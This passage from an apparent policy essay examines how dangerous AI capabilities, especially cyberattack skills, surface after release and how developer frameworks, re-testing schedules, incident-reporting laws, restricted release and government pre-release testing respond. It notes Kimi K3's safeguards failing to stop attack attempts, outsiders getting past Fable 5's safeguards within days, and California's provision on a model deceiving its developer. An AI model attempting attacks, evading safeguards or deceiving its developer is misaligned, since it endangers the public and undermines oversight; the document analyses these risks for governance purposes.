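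The released model scores below one that people could already download, which is consistent with Moonshot's aim. Moonshot is also a rare example of a company acting on this risk before release, the only stage when an open-weight developer can. Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* calls the company's account of these measurements unusually frank for a product launch.

The score doesn't show how well the reduction will last once the weights are public and anyone can train the model on the material that Moonshot left out. Unlike removing a password lock, this requires the model to learn something new, but attack code and descriptions of software flaws are easy to obtain. A stronger test would have been to fine-tune the filtered model on such material and report how much work it took to get back to 90.5%.

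Moonshot had several reasons to act. In July, British and American government testers had reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks. China had also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the new model came out. So a discovery about one model may have improved the next, which would fit OpenAI's argument, but the timing alone can't prove it.

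### Margins and re-tests in company frameworks

Most leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In principle, a framework can allow for later discoveries by setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin or by requiring new tests after release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and they point out that better scaffolds can make new protections necessary even when the model hasn't changed. Yet most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already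 identified. Their frameworks concentrate on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and give little attention to the kind of ability that users tend to discover by accident. The scores measure written promises, so a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

Anthropic scored highest in that review, and its policy is an example of how the rules have changed. A version from October 2024 called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. This rule addressed the elicitation gap, although the company used elapsed time because it had no better measure of progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that commitment.

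The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on periodic Risk Reports and outside review of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says these reports will appear every three to six months, in addition to the tests at each release, and complains that the policy no longer has any hard commitments. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, the authority to request an external review, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

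Re-testing on a fixed schedule is slow compared with the discoveries in the table. If a new method appears at a random moment, the average wait for the next re-test is half the interval between tests, or six weeks to three months for intervals of three to six months. Users found o3's skill with photographs in two days, and a six-month interval is about as long as the open-weight lag. Regular re-tests suit gradual improvements such as better scaffolds, but for sudden discoveries a developer needs a rule that a credible public demonstration triggers a new test immediately.

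Margins have some experimental support. They would have helped with GPT-4o on hacking exercises, but not with GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, where the original score was zero. There is no comparable evidence that a scheduled re-test has ever led a company to restrict a model already in use.

### Reporting incidents

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some developers to report serious incidents to officials. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign promise to send a first report within two days if their model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.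 Stelling and colleagues note that the California law also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them.

These deadlines help officials learn of incidents sooner. A campaign like the one in September 2025 would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, so officials would hear of it within days of the developer finding out. But the deadlines don't shorten the weeks in which an attacker uses a model unnoticed, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't detected.

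The reporting rules also mostly apply only after harm. If a user shows that a model can do something dangerous but nobody is hurt, that doesn't count as an incident, and the developer usually has no duty to report it within days. California makes a partial exception for a model that deceives its own developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. The European code also asks companies to update their safety assessments when they have reason to think the assessments no longer hold, which could cover the discovery of a new elicitation method.

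The reports go to officials and mostly stay confidential, so it is hard to judge whether they have prevented anything. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Until then, the best public evidence for sharing incidents comes from voluntary disclosures such as Anthropic's. These give defenders useful knowledge but do not stop attackers from adopting the same methods.

### Restricted release and government access

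A developer that discovers a dangerous ability before users do can give defenders the model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, giving it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the strongest evidence that any of these measures has worked, because the defenders would have taken longer to find those vulnerabilities without early access.

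But the figure is for flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the update. No one knows how many attacks the repairs prevented. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to exploit known but unfixed flaws more often, and finding more flaws makes that problem worse if repairs don't keep up.

The head start was also shorter than Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos might suggest. On 13 May Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cited tests in which the UK institute rated GPT-5.5, a generally available model, as comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers couldn't use it as freely as the Glasswing partners could use Mythos. But by the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3,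 which also builds complete exploits on its own.

A column on Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should put their effort into securing computer systems. The open-weight figures support the first claim if the goal is to restrict an ability permanently. A temporary restriction can still be useful, because it is meant to give people time to do the security work the column recommends.

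Governments can also look for problems before release. The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. In the one clear public case of such access, Commerce Department agencies tested Fable 5 and approved its launch, but outsiders got past its safeguards within three days. Officials may have prevented other problems that never became public, but a few weeks of testing by one more team has the same limits as the developer's own tests.

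Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because no lab can enforce their safeguards after people download the weights, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. In a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to CAISI. They published the results on 23 July 2026 and also reported that the safeguards hadn't stopped the model from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights four days later, as Forkast reports. The company cut the attack material from its next model in October, but nobody could recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.
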